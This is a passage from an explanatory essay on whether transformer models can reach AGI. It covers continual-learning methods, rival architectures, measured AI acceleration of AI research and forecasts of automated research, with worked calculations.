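| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | All the weights | Adapted best to changed facts, but was sensitive to noisy rewards |
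| Cartridges | A small added component for each stage | Little sign of new skills |
| In-place test-time training | Some weights, reset after each input | Little sign of new skills |

GEPA improved performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation did better because it trains a model on the new task while penalising it for moving far from its earlier predictions. In-place test-time training unsurprisingly did poorly, since it resets its weights after every input and so can't build on earlier ones.

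Notes were more useful when the kind of task stayed the same. Both ACE's notes and ordinary training on examples beat the unmodified model on chains of actions in web applications at every length, although success fell as the chains got longer. These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode off, and a stronger model might write better notes.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, reached a similar conclusion with a system that trains a model while people use it. On an adversarial task, changing the weights helped more with later scenarios than leaving past experience in the prompt, and it caused less forgetting. An agent can't usually rerun a real event, so the system stores each experience and trains the model on it several times.

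### Weights that change in use

Training only a few weights limits the damage to older skills. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two matrices of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and produces such an addition without a separate training run. *Transformer* compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can improve the recipes but would hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

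Google's Titans design, published in December 2024, gives a model a small memory network that keeps learning while the model runs. The memory *M* tries to predict a value *v* from a key *k*. Leaving out a term that carries over earlier changes, the update is

*M* ← (1 − α)*M* − θ∇‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. θ sets how fast the memory learns and α how fast old contents fade. Suppose that the memory is a single weight of 2, the key is 1, θ is 0.1 and nothing fades. If the true value is 5, the weight rises by 0.6. If the true value is 2.1, it rises by only 0.02. The memory therefore stores surprising events strongly and expected ones weakly, while the main model stays frozen.

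In November 2025 Google researchers generalised this idea as Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds. For example, one part might update every 100 tokens, another every 10,000 and a third every million. The fast part could learn new information while the slow part preserved older knowledge, roughly as the hippocampus and neocortex may do.

HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. It had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't show whether it could acquire new skills in real use. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the method was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that it was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made models forget a little less. Liu said people still have to choose and package the training data,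 whereas a human-level learner would have to decide for itself what to learn from new experiences.

### What happened in 2026

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel expected laboratories to release something they would call continual learning. He thought it would count as progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

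With less than a month of the year left, there is no public sign that Douglas was right. Forrester's complaint that GPT-6 Astra loses what it learns in a session afterwards is about the same problem as before. In September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that superintelligence would probably arrive by 2036, but that a failure to solve continual learning was one of the main things that could delay it beyond then.

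Patel's forecast of partial progress looks better. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model on data from real use and can update it as often as every five hours. Composer therefore learns after release, but it does so in batches, and every user gets the same model. The label is also applied to narrower products. In June, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) described a feature from the company MVTec that adapts industrial vision systems to changes on a production line. Neither product learns a new profession as an employee would.

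Some people, including the researcher Nathan Lambert, think continual learning is a distraction. Lambert called it the ultimate "nerd snipe", a puzzle too tempting for researchers to ignore, and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Better memory and longer contexts have made models more useful, but so far people can still distinguish the result from human learning.

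### Whether enough data would do instead

A company can afford to train a model very inefficiently if it pays for the training once and then uses the model billions of times. Nobody would hire a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before writing a program, but a model with the same limitation can still be worth training because it can work for millions of customers at once.

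This works best for tasks that many people share. In his December essay, Patel describes a biologist who had been deciding whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thinks the reply misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. People are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each task they do.

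A reader of the essay suggested that using many AI agents could make up for how inefficiently each one learns. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model do the same job and send their experience back for training. If the model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, it still learns as much each day as a person would in ten. The reader conceded that this fails for tasks such as winning a war, which nobody can attempt 1,000 times in parallel.

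*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers how AI companies could get data on every job. It distinguishes between too little data of a familiar kind, data of too low a quality, and data that doesn't cover a skill at all. Poor coverage could delay even the automation of AI research, because the internet has plenty of code but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments.

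Forethought expects AI systems to get past this stage and then discover a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a person's. After that, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would produce more than 300 years of experience per job. Forethought doesn't expect it to matter that the algorithm was discovered in a data centre. The algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

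This plan depends on the new algorithm. If a person takes two years to learn a job and AI needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience, as Patel estimates for driving, developers would need 2,000 to 20,000 years of recordings. That is four months from each of 6,000 to 60,000 people. Developers might find that many accountants, but many specialised jobs employ fewer than 6,000 people. Patel also finds it very implausible that automated researchers that lack a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability.

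Forethought itself describes a further obstacle, which it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand transformers well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such library will exist, and a system that needs many examples to learn will be slow to master it. It can write its own practice material, but this takes resources. Forethought thinks data problems like this would slow an AI-driven surge in AI research but probably wouldn't make it take more than twice as long.

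Companies may also refuse to share the data that gives them an advantage. Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a private copy for each customer, which would protect trade secrets but prevent the copies from learning from each other. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the surge.

Enough data on every common job could therefore produce AGI in the economic sense without human-like learning, if the part of each job not covered by training is small. It could not produce AGI in Chollet's sense, because his definition measures sample efficiency. The psychometric definition also requires a system to store new information for the long term.

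### Which gaps belong to the transformer

Developers choose to keep a deployed model's weights fixed, and Cursor's frequent updates show that they can do otherwise. Sutton is criticizing fixed weights when he complains that deployed models stop learning from experience. Catastrophic forgetting comes from training the same weights on one thing after another. Researchers first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago, long before the transformer existed, so replacing the transformer wouldn't necessarily remove it.

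The heavy computation that very long contexts require is a limitation of the transformer, or at least of standard attention. The fixed number of layers is another, because it limits how much a model can learn from its prompt in a single pass, though written reasoning gives it more passes. Titans and HOPE change the architecture to get around these limits, while LoRA and self-distillation leave it unchanged.

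Poor sample efficiency is the gap whose cause is hardest to identify. The Chinchilla curve was measured on transformers, but no other architecture has learned language from as little data as a child gets and shown general intelligence. People may learn efficiently because of a better learning rule, built-in goals or the structure of the brain. Developers could give a transformer a new learning rule or new goals, so they would need a different architecture only if the brain's structure explains the efficiency.

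## How long a successor to the transformer would take to find

If transformers can't reach AGI, when AGI arrives depends on how quickly researchers find a design that can. Nobody has a theory of intelligence from which to derive one, so they will have to find it mostly by experiment. They can build on the changes laboratories have been making to the transformer, piece by piece, for years, and AI systems now do part of this work.

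### How far the transformer has already changed

Qwen3.5, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, has full attention in only one layer out of four. The other layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a memory of fixed size instead of storing a key and a value for every earlier token. For each new token, the layer computes a key *k* and a value *v*, as ordinary attention does, and then corrects a memory matrix *S*:

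*S* ← *S* + β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ

*Sk* is what the memory currently returns for that key, and β sets how much of the error to correct. The full version also lets old contents fade. Suppose the key has length 1, the memory returns 5, and the new value is 7. With β = 1 the memory will return 7 next time, and with β = 0.5 it will return 6. Older designs of this kind added the new value to the old one and would have returned 12.

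The main benefit of using full attention in only some layers is that long texts take fewer computing resources to process. If a 60-layer model stores 1,000 numbers per token in each full-attention layer, a million-token text requires 60 billion stored numbers when every layer uses full attention, but only 15 billion when a quarter of them do. Designers keep some full attention because a fixed-size memory has to overwrite earlier information, whereas attention can retrieve an exact name or number.

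Qwen3.5 also differs from the 2017 design by dividing each feed-forward layer into many small networks and picking a few of them for each token, so it uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion weights at a time. GPT-6 Astra may pass data through some layers more than once, which would be another change from the 2017 design.

For forecasting, it is more useful to ask whether a change removes a limit that critics care about than whether the new model is still a transformer, because the second answer depends on the definition. Qwen3.5 is a transformer if the term covers any network whose positions exchange information through attention, but so is a model with one attention layer in a hundred. If every layer must follow the 2017 design, many leading models stopped being transformers years ago. Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers don't remove the limit that Sutton and Byrnes object to, which is frozen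 weights, because the layers' memory starts afresh with each new text.

A small change to the same layer does remove one limit. In 2024 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed what happens if β can be as high as 2, when it normally stays below 1. With *v* = 0, the update multiplies the memory by I − β*kk*ᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. For β = 2 and *k* = (1/√2, −1/√2), that gives

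I − 2*kk*ᵀ = (0 1; 1 0)

which swaps the two columns of the memory. One such layer can therefore track the five cups described earlier through any number of swaps in a single pass, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers almost certainly can't do. The cost is a little less parallelism. Transformers can already track the cups by writing down each step, however, so this makes a known ability cheaper and doesn't add a new one.

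### Three kinds of rival

State-space models, such as Mamba (2023), drop attention altogether. Each layer keeps a state *h* and updates it with every input *x*:

*h* ← *a* × *h* + *b* × *x*

In Mamba, *a* and *b* depend on the current token, so the model can learn what to keep. If *a* stays at 0.99, 37% of a signal survives 100 tokens. If *a* drops to nearly 0, the layer clears its memory.

Looped models run the same layers several times. A block of 20 layers used four times gives 80 layers of processing with the weights of 20. Latent-reasoning models feed a vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. A token from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of thousands of numbers can carry far more, including several possible next steps at once.

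Pathway, an American start-up, published a brain-inspired design called Dragon Hatchling in September 2025. While the model runs, the link between two of its artificial neurons grows stronger if activity in one follows activity in the other. Only about 5% of the neurons are active at a time. Brain-inspired designs overlap with the other two kinds. The version of Dragon Hatchling that runs on ordinary AI chips is mathematically close to a state-space model. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient, loosely follows the brain by pairing a slow planning module with a fast one, and it also runs in loops.

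The fairest comparisons train a rival and a transformer of similar size on the same data:

| Design | Weights | Test | Rival | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 with a little attention (Nvidia, 2024) | 8 billion | Average of 12 standard tests | 2.65 points higher | – |
| Kimi Linear, a DeltaNet hybrid (Moonshot, 2025) | 48 billion, 3 billion in use | MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test | 51.0 | 47.2 |
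| Coconut, latent reasoning (Meta, 2024) | GPT-2 size | School mathematics | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | GPT-2 size | Logic puzzles that need search | 97.0% | 77.5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (ARC Prize's test, 2025) | 27 million | ARC-AGI-1 | Up to about 5 points higher | – |
| Dragon Hatchling (Pathway, 2025) | 10 million to 1 billion | Language and translation | About equal | About equal |

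The best state-space results come from hybrids that include some attention layers. Nvidia's researchers found that pure Mamba models fell behind on tasks such as looking up a number in a long phone book, and that four attention layers out of 56 were enough to fix this. Coconut did worse at arithmetic than the same model writing out its reasoning in words, but better at puzzles where the model had to keep track of several routes.

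Looping saves memory more than it saves computation. In October 2025, researchers led by ByteDance reported that Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion weights, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so each token takes about as much computation as in a model with 10 billion weights. Ouro's training data also differed from that of those models. In separate controlled tests, looping helped a model combine the facts it had stored but not store more of them.

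All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the gains are mostly modest. An advantage can grow with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, so the table may understate a rival's advantage. A more serious problem is that the tests measure accuracy after ordinary training. They don't show that any of these designs learns from much less data or keeps learning for years, which are the improvements a successor would most need to make.

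### Why Jerry Tworek left OpenAI

Jerry Tworek helped lead the work on OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models. He left OpenAI in January 2026, after about seven years, and founded Core Automation to look for a new architecture. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on his plans, he was once a "reinforcement learning maximalist" who believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He now says it has not led to AGI.

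许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化* summarises an interview in which Tworek still calls reinforcement learning a necessary step but names the transformer as the bottleneck. He thinks nobody has replaced it because trying takes too much effort and computing power. The code for a new design was very hard to write, and if the design worked at small scale, its inventor still had to win over colleagues and get a large share of the company's computers. Many ideas got no further. He says a new company can't win by training transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

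Tworek expects coding agents to change this by making unusual designs easy to build. He wants to build a model that learns while people use it. People at Core Automation still supply the ideas, because he finds agents carry out clear instructions very well but aren't yet good at open-ended exploration or at forming precise hypotheses. He says cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make research 30 times faster, and he expects that in about two years the whole cycle, from hypothesis to test, will run without people.

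Writing code faster doesn't shorten the training run. If a month's experiment consists of 20 days of programming and 10 days of computing, and agents cut the programming to one day, the experiment still takes 11 days, which is about 2.7 times faster. Making it 30 times faster would also require much smaller tests, which may miss an advantage that appears only at scale.

Tworek holds one of the mixed positions described at the start, since he rejects the transformer but thinks experiment can find a replacement. If he is right about the cost of testing alternatives, the transformer's long dominance is weak evidence that it is the best design, because few rivals have been fully tested. He also has a company to promote, and it has not yet published a model that supports his case.

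The large laboratories are also looking for a successor. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, left Google to become OpenAI's head of architecture research, according to 虎嗅's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back from his start-up. OpenAI's hiring of Shazeer is some evidence against Scott Alexander's assumption that laboratories will neglect new paradigms as long as scaling works, although Shazeer may spend his time improving the transformer.

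### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

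Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind that estimate. Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In that case, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

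Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also notes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by Anthropic's own published measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and took part in more than 90%. It didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. The work Claude led could be the most routine, so its share of the discoveries could be smaller than 26%.

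Another of Anthropic's tests measured research judgement more directly, by having Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. However, choosing the next step in a project that somebody else designed is easier than choosing the project.

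Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training computation. Suppose that each used to contribute half. Computation still grows at its old rate, so it still contributes 0.5. For total progress to rise from 1 to 2, the contribution from methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which is three times its old rate.
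2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computation). Tripling it with the same computers takes nine times as much labour.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this estimate. But by the same reasoning, ten times the labour gives only two to three times the rate of discovery, because the supply of computers limits research. METR's evidence is also about improving models that Anthropic already knows how to build, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps in finding a new kind of model.

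### Whether the search has a measure to follow

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to transform AI research because companies can measure what they want from that research. In November, he argued that this could make it extremely valuable to try thousands of arbitrary changes to a training recipe, and that models suit such a search because they are persistent and can connect ideas from many fields.

Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into something a system can improve without cheating. Patel replied that good measures already exist. They include the loss on text that a model hasn't seen, how fast a system masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that advances in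 learning methods tend to help with many tasks at once, so researchers can find them without a perfect measure.

The last point is Patel's strongest, because the transformer did spread from translation to almost everything else. His list of measures is less convincing. Loss is a poor guide to which abilities a model has. Nearly every candidate would fail to discover general relativity, so that test, like the IQ test for bacteria in Clune's paper, couldn't separate promising designs from hopeless ones. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 chose their test with great care, yet Astra got almost full marks without having everything the test was meant to indicate. It already masters the new games in fewer actions than most people but still lacks lasting memory.

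A successor that learned continually would need a different kind of measure, such as how well a system does a job after six months of doing it. That test takes six months unless someone finds a quick substitute, and choosing the substitute is the problem Wu describes.

Computing power is the next constraint. A laboratory that sets aside 10²⁶ operations for testing new designs can run 10,000 tests of 10²² operations each, or 100 tests of 10²⁴. AI researchers can suggest any number of designs, but they can't test more of them at a given size without more computers or better ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones. A science of trained networks would help the search most by improving those predictions.

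The writer Ramez Naam made a broader objection in 2014: an AI able to improve itself won't do so explosively if each improvement is harder than the last. He pointed to Intel, whose engineers used computers to design better chips, then used computers with those chips to design the next ones. Chips improved steadily for decades without an explosion. So far AI research hasn't hit such a limit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a year is a short time, and researchers will spend most of it improving familiar designs.

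Finally, a successor might need a conceptual leap that testing alone would not supply. In a discussion that Patel hosted in September, Charlie O'Neill said that much depends on how far today's recipe, the transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If a chain of small improvements connects the two, automated researchers should be able to follow it. But if every small step away from the transformer makes results worse, a search that keeps only changes that improve scores will stay with the transformer. John Schulman added that models which write far more code than a person don't make researchers 100 times more productive, because the models have weaker judgement and can't check their own work well enough.

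The transformer needed no such leap, since its designers combined existing parts. But it is only one case, and it solved a problem that its designers could measure in an afternoon. Tworek's remark that agents are poor at open-ended exploration suggests that, for now, people would have to make any leap needed.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on the subject in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

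The question doesn't mention transformers, though people often cite this result as a verdict on them. Someone could choose "unlikely" because they think AGI needs a new architecture, a new training method, better data or a way to keep learning, and only the need for a new architecture would rule out the transformer. The question also includes no date and doesn't cover how long the missing idea would take to find.

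Models have improved a lot since the survey came out, when the best scored a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and had not solved any famous open problem in mathematics. Some respondents have probably changed their minds. Others could fairly say they were right, because developers got from those models to GPT-6 with a great deal of reinforcement learning and better harnesses as well as scale. "Current approaches" means something different every year, so respondents to a new survey with the same wording would be answering a different question.

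Individual forecasts are more recent and more precise. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability, but his new forecast depends on them doing something close to that.

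In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together two people who disagree about the speed of that process. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will set off a runaway improvement in software within three years, using a roughly fixed stock of computers and data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such a runaway above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, unless companies slow down substantially. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei called for such a slowdown in September.

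Their disagreement is largely about whether improvements get easier or harder to find once AI does the research. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The first ten doublings would take 27 months in total if each took 20% less time than the one before, but almost 17 years if each took 25% more. A fairly small difference in the ratio between successive doubling times therefore separates an explosion from ordinary progress, and nobody has measured that ratio well.

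Neither Kokotajlo's forecast nor Erdil's depends much on whether the transformer can reach AGI as it stands. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems learn inefficiently, but he expects that limitation to "melt away" once AI does the research. Erdil's forecast is later mainly because he doubts that AI doing AI research would lead to runaway progress.

### How much it matters whether transformers are enough

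A short calculation shows why the dispute over the transformer can matter less than the speed of the search. Let *p* be the chance that systems based on the transformer can reach AGI. Let *a* be the chance of AGI by some date if they can, and *b* the chance by the same date if they can't and researchers need a successor. The overall chance is

*P* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The table uses invented numbers for 2035. In it, *a* is 80%, because even a sufficient architecture might take until after 2035 to train properly. The middle value of *b* comes from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb described earlier. If laboratories need two years to scale up a new design, they have seven years to find one, and the chance of an advance as important as the transformer in that time is 7/(9 + 7), or 44%. If AI makes the search three times faster, seven years count as 21, and the chance is 21/(9 + 21), or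 70%. The lowest value, 10%, applies if a successor needs a rare conceptual leap.

| Search for a successor | *b* | *P* if *p* is 20% | *P* if *p* is 50% | *P* if *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| At the past rate | 44% | 51% | 62% | 73% |
| Three times faster | 70% | 72% | 75% | 78% |

If the search is slow, a sceptic about transformers (*p* = 20%) and an enthusiast (*p* = 80%) get values of *P* that differ by 42 percentage points, but if it is fast, the difference is only 6. In general, the change in *P* equals the change in *p* multiplied by *a* − *b*, so *p* matters less as *b* approaches *a*. The two faster rows rest on the optimistic assumption that the next big advance would be enough for AGI.

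There would hardly be time to find a successor and train it at full size by the end of 2028. If *a* were 40% and *b* 5%, the sceptic's forecast would be 12% and the enthusiast's 33%. Anyone who expects AGI within two years therefore has to rely mostly on the transformer or something very close to it.

The value of *b* depends on why transformers fall short, although the formula treats it as a separate number. If they lack something that AI research doesn't need, such as skill at handling physical objects, transformer-based systems could still automate the research and find a successor quickly. They might instead lack the judgement to pick a promising idea, or the ability to build up expertise over years. That weakness would keep them from finding a successor as well as from reaching AGI, and people would have to do the hardest part of the search at human speed.
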